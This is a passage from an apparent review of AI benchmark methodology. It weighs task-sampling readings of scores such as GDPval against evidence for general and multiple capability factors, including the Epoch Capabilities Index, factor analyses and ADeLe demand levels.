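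Dhar and colleagues reject two further assumptions: stability, the idea that some fixed set of tasks will always represent what matters, and realism, the idea that a real property called intelligence produces the scores. They point out that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often described as a test of intelligence, don't reliably do better on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. They also see no need to bring in intelligence if overlapping demands can explain why performance on different tasks correlates.

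Dhar and colleagues support their argument that generality doesn't need realism with a thought experiment about three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who optimises average performance succeeds, while the one who looks for a single "athletic intelligence" fails because the sports make incompatible demands. This is not very convincing, because the successful robot faces the same demands and, by their account, learns a representation that transfers across all three sports. A realist would readily call that representation athletic ability. Their definition of generality still works, though, since anyone can calculate an average without settling what produces it.

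Two models can also have the same average even though one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Dhar and colleagues therefore sensibly want to plot success against difficulty. They also want to measure generality by 1/S, where S is the spread of a model's successes along the difficulty scale. The plot is more informative than 1/S, which can be lower for the more capable model. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond gets 1.22, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 4 gets only 0.43, because the second model's successes cover a wider range.

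Averaging over n independently drawn tasks reduces the error in estimating a model's overall average by a factor of about √n. Adding items to each task does not reduce the error that comes from sampling only a few tasks. If a model's true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points from task to task, then four tasks leave a standard error of at least 10 points in the overall average, even with a million items in each.

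All of this depends on Q, and someone has to decide how much law should count compared with chess. One way is to look at what employers pay people to do.

### GDPval, a sample of paid work

To choose occupations for *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector they looked for the occupations with the largest total wages and kept those in which at least 60% of the work was digital. To calculate that share, they had GPT-4o classify the tasks listed in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupation database, as digital or not, and weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

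Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, at least 30 for each occupation. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. An expert needs about seven hours on average to complete one. Each task went through an average of five reviews, in which other professionals commented on it and its author revised it.

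Experts in each task's field graded 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, by comparing a model's deliverable with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 results, won or tied 47.6% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

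GDPval is a good example of how useful the task reading can be. A reader who knows how Patwardhan and colleagues chose and graded the tasks can understand its score of 47.6% without any view on machine intelligence. The score means that, on assignments like these, experts found the model's work at least as good as a professional's almost half the time.

The phrase "assignments like these" is broad, however. Each occupation has only five graded tasks, so a single task is worth 20 percentage points of an occupation's score, and the result is much better evidence about the whole collection than about nurses or lawyers in particular. The professionals also chose which pieces of work to turn into tasks, so the tasks are not a random sample of their work. Graders compare the model's report with a human's, so an acceptable report can lose to an excellent one, and an unusable report can beat a poor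 one. An employer who needs to know how often the work is good enough would have to set a standard and grade against that.

Predicting performance in ordinary use from the test is harder still. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that requires communication with other people, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. They also put the full context of each task in the prompt, whereas employees often have to find out what the task is. Performance fell in a separate experiment that supplied less context. Telling GPT-5 to check its work carefully and look at its documents as images raised its win rate by five percentage points. The score therefore measures a model with a particular prompt and tools, and an office with a different set-up may get different results.

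Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but they don't think even high scores would imply that AI could take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

### How well benchmarks sample their domains

Few benchmark makers take as much care over sampling. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024. The experts recorded what each benchmark's makers had done:

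| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark should measure | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Drew at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Took items only from readily available data | 12.3% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

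The percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The first line also overstates how well benchmarks define what they measure, because nearly half of the definitions concern something whose meaning is contested, such as harmlessness. Only about 41% of the benchmarks have a widely accepted definition of their target.

Bean and colleagues present this as a problem for claims about abstract qualities such as reasoning, but it also weakens the task reading. The standard error in the security example is justified only if the exercises are a random sample. More than half of the benchmarks included items that their makers deliberately picked to cover a defined space. Picking items this way can give good content validity, but there is then no formula for the margin of error.

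Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, to show how convenient data can mislead in ways that are easy to miss. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME score is a poor guide to how it handles the same kind of problem with large, awkward numbers. A cautious reader who treats the score as a measure of its own task has to define that task as "competition problems with easy arithmetic", which is not what most people have in mind when they quote the score.

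Even if every benchmark sampled its own domain perfectly, most work would lie outside all of them. In October 2026, Mercor, a company that sells evaluation and training data for AI, published *A benchmark map of the US economy*, which compares 29 benchmarks with the tasks that O\*NET lists for American jobs. A language model matched each benchmark prompt to the relevant tasks, and a task counted as covered if at least five prompts matched it. The benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%, spread over 208 of 923 occupations. In computing and mathematics, 29 of 36 occupations had some coverage, compared with 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. The benchmarks covered many of the tasks that lawyers do but hardly any that legal secretaries or court clerks do.

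Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that benchmarks cover little or not at all. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because its list of 29 benchmarks is incomplete, and Mercor limited the number per job family and excluded those on which leading models already do very well. Under the task reading, high scores on the excluded benchmarks are useful evidence, so leaving them out makes the gaps look larger than they are. Mercor also has a commercial interest in finding gaps, although it is open about the list's limitations.

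Its matching method comes from *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, in which Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) got a much higher figure. They mapped 43 benchmarks for AI agents and found that together these covered 56.5% of work domains. They appear to have counted whole job families, since O\*NET has 23 broad families and 13 out of 23 is 56.5%. At that level, a few contract-drafting tasks could count as coverage of law. Whether benchmarks cover 5% or half of American work therefore depends largely on how finely the work is divided, and a task reader who wants to make claims about a particular job needs the fine division.

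Wang and colleagues also found that the benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. They estimate that management is 88% digital, yet only 1.4% of the benchmark examples concern it. They attribute the imbalance mostly to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to specify and check.

O\*NET's list of tasks is incomplete. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* describes a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, whose researchers interviewed workers in just six occupations and found 79 tasks that the list omits.

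### Tasks that nobody sampled

Some researchers conclude from gaps like these that evaluating general-purpose models one task at a time is hopeless. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that such models face too many kinds of tasks for anyone to explain their successes and failures by features specific to each task. They want to explain these results by general capabilities, and they rate both tasks and models on a common set of scales.

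They add that an average score is a poor predictor of success on individual problems, even within its own benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME. A person who knew only this average would have to predict the same 79.8% chance of success for a very easy AIME problem and a very hard one. The average also poorly predicts performance on other mathematics benchmarks.

A defender of the task reading can answer the point about averages by noting that the 79.8% only estimates the chance of solving a problem picked at random. Anyone who cares about hard problems can sort the items by difficulty and report separate success rates, just as one can separate web flaws from memory errors, without making any claim about an underlying ability. If the score doesn't carry over to another benchmark, that is a good reason not to assume it would.

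A defender of this reading would answer the broader objection by testing the new task. A hospital that wants a model to summarise discharge notes can try it on 200 of last month's notes, have doctors check the summaries, and learn more than it could from any general index. Anyone who wants to predict such results from a general scale has to check the scale against trials like this one anyway. Where nobody has run a trial, the defender would say it is better to admit ignorance than to guess confidently from a mathematics score.

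That works well for the hospital, which knows what it wants the model to do and can wait for the results, but less well for a developer deciding whether to release a model to millions of people. They will use it for things the developer hasn't thought of, some of them dangerous, and the developer can't run a trial of each one first. The developer still has to decide, even if it refuses to predict anything about untested tasks, and a rough prediction from other scores may be better than none, provided it beats chance.

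## The case for one general capability behind the scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a developer can roughly predict how a model will do on untested tasks. The simplest explanation is that one general capability affects nearly all the scores. If so, a few tests should be enough to estimate that capability.

### A general factor in 591 models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for such a capability with the methods psychologists use on people. For the journal version, published in 2024, they collected the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many of these models were close copies of one another, which could have inflated the correlations, so they kept only 591. Two less strict ways of removing copies gave very similar results.

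The 12 tests were chosen to cover reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. All 66 correlations between them were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99, and the average was 0.73, whereas mental tests given to people typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor explained 65.6% of the total variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. In the final bifactor model, the tests had an average loading of 0.81 on the general factor. The tests that also depended on the narrower factor for reading and knowledge had an average loading of only 0.50 on that factor.

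The comparison with people is a little unfair. Models don't get tired, so they can take very long tests, which leave less noise in the scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a good intelligence test does, omitting spatial ability, for example. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, so their shared format may also have raised the correlations.

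Ilić and Gignac also compared the general factor with each model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. Across 577 models, the correlation was 0.54, or 0.62 when they used ranks. Models improved quickly with size up to about 10 billion parameters and much more slowly after that. A correlation of 0.54 means that size accounts for less than a third of the variance in the general factor, so training data and methods could explain much of the rest.

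The researchers called the factor "artificial general ability" because it might reflect achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training, rather than intelligence. When IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman objected that it was built to answer that kind of question and would probably do badly on reasoning tasks. A language model could similarly do well on many exams because it has learned from a lot of similar text. A high general factor would then predict performance well on familiar kinds of work, but less well on problems unlike anything in the training data.

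These results describe the models of March 2024. Half had fewer than about 7.3 billion parameters, and on average they solved only 18% of the school word problems in GSM8K, one of the 12 tests.

### The same pattern in newer models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten harder benchmarks, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, programming, command-line work and conversations with customers. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the total variance.

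Every benchmark had a high loading, from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. The customer-service benchmark's loading was 0.82. If the single factor is all that GPQA Diamond and the customer-service benchmark share, their scores should correlate at 0.94 × 0.82 = 0.77, which is a strong correlation between answering physics and chemistry questions and dealing with customers.

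In August 2026, Zhu found a similar result in recent models, so the pattern isn't confined to the small models of 2024. Parallel analysis can miss abilities that correlate strongly with one another, but a factor that explains three quarters of the variance is useful even if there are others.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Haznitrama and colleagues could use factor analysis because Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on many models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also covers models that were tested on quite different benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index uses 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models released since 2023. Epoch AI runs 13 of them itself. It takes results for another 32 from outside leaderboards and for the remaining 14, mostly older tests, from developers' own reports.

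Epoch AI first makes the scores comparable by rescaling them so that random guessing counts as 0% and by allowing for known errors in the tests. For example, in the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 43% of the problems in the first three tiers had errors. A perfect model could therefore expect to score only 57%, which Epoch AI counts as 100%. If a model was tested on a benchmark at several settings, such as more or less time to reason, the index uses its highest score. Epoch AI includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end give little information about how capable a model is.

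The table of scores is still mostly empty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of all the possible combinations. Models that took more than one test connect the rest. Here are some of the scores that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index:

| Model | GSM8K (school word problems) | OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | FrontierMath | ECI |
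|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17% | – | – | 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | – | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 58% | 3% | 139 |
| GPT-5 | – | 87% | 25% | 150 |

Llama 2 7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here. But GPT-4o mini's scores show that the competition problems are much harder than the school problems, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's show that FrontierMath is harder still. These differences in difficulty are enough to place all four models on one scale.

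Some of these connections are weak. A score of 3% on FrontierMath barely distinguishes a model that is close to solving many more of the problems from one that is far from it. Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks yet, so Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are. In practice, the other benchmarks provide many more connections than the three in the table.

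Ho and colleagues fitted the index by adjusting every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which finds a range of plausible values for each of these and also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. A model's published ECI is the average of its plausible capability values, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical assumptions hold.

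Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 set the scale, so their values are fixed by definition and have no intervals. The other models' intervals show the uncertainty in where each model stands relative to those two. They don't show whether a 10-point gain means the same thing at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

### How much one number captures

Ho and colleagues measured how closely the formula's predictions matched the actual scores using R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. One capability number per model therefore accounts for most of the differences between models on a typical benchmark with many scores.

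Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. An Epoch AI analysis that Ho and colleagues cite had already found, in essentially the same data, a second component that fits this pattern.

Epoch AI also calculated rank correlations between benchmarks, which depend only on the order in which models finish. The median correlation was 0.73 across either 15 or 17 benchmarks (Epoch AI gives both numbers). The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. If coding and mathematics drew on largely separate abilities, we would expect a bigger gap.

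But including both old and new models raises correlations, as Epoch AI points out about benchmarks that cover several years. Results on one of them, METR Time Horizons, run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, which would beat GPT-2 XL on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough in ability that other benchmarks could rank them differently. Some pairs of benchmarks also had only five models in common, so individual correlations can be far off. The figures are good evidence that models improve broadly from one generation to the next, but weaker evidence about how to choose between two models released in the same month.

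### What a single scale is useful for

Epoch AI says the leading models usually all score close to 100% on a benchmark within one to three years, after which it can no longer be used to compare them. A scale that combines easy and hard tests stays useful for longer. Epoch AI used one to compare progress before and after the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability.

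Such a scale might also give early warning if progress speeds up. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method could detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. An alarm would therefore be a reason to look more closely, but only weak evidence that progress had sped up.

Combining tests also reduces noise. Suppose a general factor explains 75% of the variance in each of ten benchmarks, which is the average that Haznitrama and colleagues found. A single benchmark would correlate with the factor at 0.87, and the plain average of all ten at 0.98, because the quirks of individual tests partly cancel out. This works only if the quirks are unrelated. If a developer trains a model to do well on benchmarks in general, every score rises together and averaging doesn't remove the increase.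 Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, may do this more than others. The index would then make those models look closer to the leading ones than they are.

The most interesting use of the index is to predict results that were not used to build it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR measures task length by timing people on a range of tasks. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours.

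Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using a random 60% or so of the models METR had tested, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The R² was 0.85. When they used scores on individual benchmarks instead, the median R² was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. SWE-bench Verified did worse than predicting the average horizon for every model, which is surprising for a test of software work.

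Under the paper's formula, the predicted time horizon doubles with every 0.19 increase in capability on the paper's scale. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a doubling corresponded to an increase of about 5 points on that index.

This is a success for the general index, though perhaps a smaller one than an R² of 0.85 suggests. Capabilities and time horizons have both risen steadily, and a random split puts old and new models in both groups. Release date alone would probably predict much of the variation in time horizon. A harder test would be to predict which of several models released within the same few months has the longest time horizon.

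Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, with some internal benchmarks added. A statistical consultant's post, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, read the values off a published plot and found an R² above 0.99 with METR's 50% time horizons, measured on the same models used to fit the line. It also predicted time horizons for two models that METR had not yet measured, 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's longest task at the time took 30 hours, so METR could not have confirmed the second prediction. At an 80% success rate, the predictions were 2.6 and 5.5 hours, which METR could check with its existing tasks.

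### An index that is only an average

Artificial Analysis also publishes a single number for each model, but calculates it differently. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each count for 25%, and Artificial Analysis sets the weight of each test within them. FrontierCode 2.0, in which models make changes to real software projects, counts for 15% of the index, and GDP.pdf, in which they answer questions about long documents, counts for 5%. A model that gains 10 percentage points on FrontierCode therefore gains 1.5 points on the index, while the same gain on GDP.pdf adds 0.5.

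The index's weights reflect a judgement about what matters, and a buyer who agrees with that judgement can use the index without believing in a general capability. But like any average, the index changes meaning when its tests change. None of the ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues took from Artificial Analysis is still in the index in the same form, though newer versions of two are.

In the ECI, a benchmark counts for more if it separates models sharply near the level of the model in question, and nobody sets these weights by hand. For example, ARC-AGI's slope is about 2.6 times as steep as WeirdML's. If the two were equally noisy, an ARC-AGI score would carry about seven times as much information about a model near the difficulty they share. The idea is that there is a capability to estimate and that some tests measure it better than others.

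The choice of benchmarks still matters. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any information. Epoch AI also acknowledges in *Domain-specific ECI* that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a model that was excellent at finding software flaws and mediocre at everything else would get a low ECI. A believer in general capability would reply that such models are rare, a claim that can be checked.

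### Is the index circular?

An obvious objection to much of this evidence is that an index made from tests that correlate with one another is bound to correlate with those tests. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and the benchmarks in its correlation table. If 15 tests all correlate with one another at 0.73, their plain average will correlate with each of them at 0.86, so the 0.90 adds very little evidence beyond the 0.73, as Epoch AI more or less says itself. The R² values of 0.71 and 0.81 have the same weakness, because Ho and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with scores they had used to fit it.

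Better evidence has to come from data that weren't used in the fit. The correlation with parameter count is evidence of this kind, since a model's size isn't a test score. So is the original prediction of METR's time horizons, which were not among the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used. Epoch AI has since added METR Time Horizons to the index, so a correlation between the two is no longer an independent check on the current version.

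Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for AI models. In one, the model completes a pattern of shapes or symbols. In another, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without looking in the same place twice. In the third, it works out a rule for sorting cards and notices when the rule changes. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks, as one would expect if a general capability affected both. With only ten models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.97, and scores on the picture version of the pattern test barely correlated with the benchmark average (0.09).

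In the largest outside check, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest. Half of the predictions were within 4.6 percentage points of the true score. That is about as accurate as one could hope for, because running the same benchmark with different testing software can change a score by more than 5 points.

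They also predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release plus five of the new model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points. This resembles the situation of a developer who has run a few tests on a new model and wants to know how it would do on the others. The hidden scores had no influence on the predictions, so the result is hard to dismiss as circular.

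The result applies to tasks that already have benchmarks, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that a predictable benchmark may still be worth running because it can show where a model fails. They also varied how many numbers they used to describe each model, and recovered the hidden scores best with two, which complicates the case for a single general capability.

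## The case for several distinct abilities

If two numbers describe a model better than one, benchmark scores probably depend on more than one capability. Some researchers conclude that models have several abilities, which usually improve together but don't always. For example, a developer might train a small model to reason well without giving it much knowledge. Its overall score would then be a poor predictor of how well it does in both algebra and history.

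Some researchers use factor analysis to extract these abilities from patterns in the scores. Others define the abilities first and then judge how much of each a question requires.

### Three factors, then eight

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models released between 2020 and January 2023, including several versions of GPT-3. The models' scores on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, had an average correlation of 0.56. The Hull method, which they used to choose the number of factors, gave three. It identifies the point where adding more factors would complicate the statistical model without making it fit much better.

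Each factor takes its name from the tasks with the highest loadings on it. Comprehension covered tasks such as summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage. Reasoning covered mathematics and pattern problems, and language modelling covered predicting the next word in ordinary text. Together the three factors explained 82% of the variance. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22.

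The best evidence that these are separate abilities concerns instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions. Models with this training tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling, which is predicting the next word of a text (−0.50). A single capability can't rise and fall at the same time. However, the tuned models may have differed in other ways too, so the training may not be the cause. Few users care about language modelling itself, and this result is much weaker evidence that the abilities they do care about, such as comprehension and reasoning, are separate from each other.

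The three-factor model also fitted badly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second analysis, with a method better suited to small samples, produced similar groups. Some loadings were still odd. Two tests of deduction loaded only weakly on the reasoning factor, while a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions had one of the strongest loadings.

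Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found eight factors:

- general language understanding
- entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and bias
- long-document comprehension
- instruction following and text generation
- answering questions in specialised fields
- social and ethical judgement
- precision and fidelity to facts
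- graduate-level reasoning

Maimon and colleagues chose the number of factors using Kaiser's rule, which tends to keep too many in a table of this size, together with a threshold of 85% of the variance. They also required the factors to be uncorrelated, which spreads any general ability across all eight. Finding eight factors is therefore weak evidence against a general factor, and they don't present eight as the one correct number.

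Two language models proposed the factors' names from summaries of the leading tasks. Some groups are informative. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests, but GPQA belongs to graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA to long-document comprehension, because TriviaQA mostly requires finding the evidence. Other groups are less convincing. Recognising paraphrases in news stories and drawing conclusions from legal contracts both fall under general language understanding, and Maimon and colleagues suggest this is because both are fairly easy for models. If so, that factor partly reflects the tasks' difficulty rather than a shared skill.

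The profiles can still be useful to a buyer who needs a model to be strong on only one or two of the eight factors. Maimon and colleagues compare two models with almost identical ratings, 1322 and 1316, on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The two models had quite different strengths across the factors.

### Separating ability from size

Kearns suspects that the largest factors in such studies mostly reflect model size. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor, for example, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Psychologists' factor models don't include size, because people have no parameter count. If larger AI models do better on almost every test, their advantage will appear in a factor model as a broad ability.

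Scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size or the computation used to train it, and some researchers have extended them to benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues replaced size with the principal components of a set of benchmark scores, which they treated as capabilities. But principal components have no error term, so the quirks of individual tests get mixed into the capabilities.

Kearns's *structured capabilities model* combines the two approaches in two steps:

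capability = weight × ln(parameters) + remainder

adjusted score = sum of (loading × capability) + unique part

The first step lets a model's size affect each capability, and the remainder allows two AI models of the same size to differ. The second step is an ordinary factor model, whose unique part is the error term that principal component analysis lacks. The adjusted score is the benchmark score corrected for guessing and then converted to log-odds.

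Kearns used the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, including logic problems and sarcasm detection. Kearns predicted each task's scores from model size alone, subtracted the predictions from the actual scores and correlated what was left. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the correlation between tasks, but the remaining correlation is about as high as psychologists find between mental tests in people.

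Neither number shows how much general ability there is. Parameter count is a crude measure of scale because two models of the same size can have very different amounts of training data, and some of the remaining 0.48 may reflect that difference. But if extra parameters make a model more capable, subtracting their effect removes real ability, just as adjusting people's strength for their muscle mass would hide real differences in strength.

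In an ordinary factor model of the raw scores, the largest factor explained 72% of the common variance and the next 16%. In the structured model, the three largest explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns takes this as a sign that the structured model removed a factor that was a proxy for size. But a version that used log-odds without a size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The conversion to log-odds seems to have broken up the dominant factor, so whether these data show one large ability or two depends partly on the units of the scores. Adding size improved the trade-off between fit and complexity but made other measures of fit slightly worse.

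Kearns also tested predictions by hiding one task at a time and estimating five capabilities from the other 18. Kearns used the weakest 80% of models on the hidden task to estimate how it depended on those capabilities, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The structured model had a mean squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. It beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of the average gain came from a single task. Since both methods used five dimensions, the comparison doesn't show whether five abilities predict better than one.

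### Defining the abilities first

Zhou and colleagues start from the questions instead. In their method, ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), which they published in *Nature* in April 2026, a language model rates how much each question demands on 18 scales:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| General abilities (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; abstraction and learning; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing the limits of one's knowledge; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
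| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences, including medicine and law; everyday knowledge; formal sciences, such as mathematics; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unusual the question is); volume (how long it takes to complete) |

Zhou and colleagues count two abilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks would require a lot of one and little of the other. By this standard, logic and social understanding are separate abilities even if every existing model is equally good at both. Positive correlations among all the test scores are therefore compatible with their list of abilities. Factors extracted from scores can also change with the choice of models, while the scales for these abilities stay the same.

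Each scale has a written rubric with examples for levels 0 to 5. The knowledge levels correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. As a rule of thumb for all the scales, about one person in ten should be able to answer a level 2 question, and one in a thousand a level 4 question. Zhou and colleagues have not yet calibrated these proportions on real people.

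GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 of the questions, three researchers per question, and discussed their larger disagreements. Agreement between their consensus ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good.

One example in Zhou and colleagues' supplement is a medical question about a 58-year-old man. It gets a 5 for applied sciences, a 4 for natural sciences, and a 3 each for verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and atypicality. Nothing else gets more than a 2, and the question requires no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds.

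Zhou and colleagues then run a model on the whole set of questions to measure its abilities. To find its success rate in natural sciences at level 4, they keep only questions that demand a 4 in natural sciences and no more than a 4 in anything else. This excludes the medical question, which a model might get wrong for lack of medical knowledge. That question counts towards applied sciences at level 5 instead. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

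Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model, had an ability score of 4.3 in natural sciences and answered 62% of the questions in that comparison correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability score at 4.3. This stability is the advantage Burden wanted from measuring the largest maze a system can reliably solve.

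With an ability of 4.3 in natural science, the model has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding on questions that require level 4. The medical question also requires level 5 in applied sciences. If the model's ability there were only 4, it would probably fail, and the obvious explanation would be a lack of medical knowledge. Repeating this for all 18 scales gives the model's ability profile.

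For more exact predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate random forest for each model, using only that model's results. A random forest is a statistical method that combines many decision trees. Each forest takes a question's 18 demand levels, along with how hard the answer is to guess, and returns the probability that the model will answer correctly.

The profiles can also explain results that seem to conflict. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on the school word problems in GSM8K but only 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both are described as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model's quantitative ability was 4.5 and its logical ability 4.3. A typical GSM8K problem requires only a quantitative level of 2 and a logical level of 1, while OlymMATH Hard often requires levels of 4 or 5. The model scored slightly lower on GPQA (59.1%) than on OlymMATH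 Easy (61.8%) because GPQA, though it requires less reasoning, also requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

### How well the scales predict

Zhou and colleagues tested their predictors on 15 models, from the small, old Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. They report AUROC, which is the chance that a predictor gave a higher probability of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

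| Information used for prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, read by a specially trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average of the numerical codes for the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

These figures are averages weighted toward the more accurate models. For individual models, predictions from demand levels scored from 0.77 to 0.88 on familiar tasks, from 0.73 to 0.85 on new tasks and from 0.68 to 0.83 on new benchmarks. GPT-4o was the most predictable in all three settings. The score for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

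The demand levels are most useful when the benchmark is new, which is when a user most needs a prediction. Predicting from a benchmark's average score always gives an AUROC of 0.5. But all 15 models date from before March 2025, and few questions are at level 5 or above, so estimates of abilities beyond 5 depend heavily on the curves' built-in assumption that success falls to zero at level 20. Measuring today's leading models would require much harder questions.

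### What 14 benchmarks measure

The demand levels also provide a way to check what a benchmark tests. Zhou and colleagues say that a benchmark is *sensitive* to an ability if its questions have an average demand of at least 2 on that scale and a standard deviation of at least 1. A benchmark is *specific* if its average demand is below 2 on every scale it doesn't claim to measure. This table shows the 14 benchmarks that were sensitive to at least one scale, with scales that match the makers' claims in italics:

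| Benchmark | What its makers say it measures | Scales it is sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
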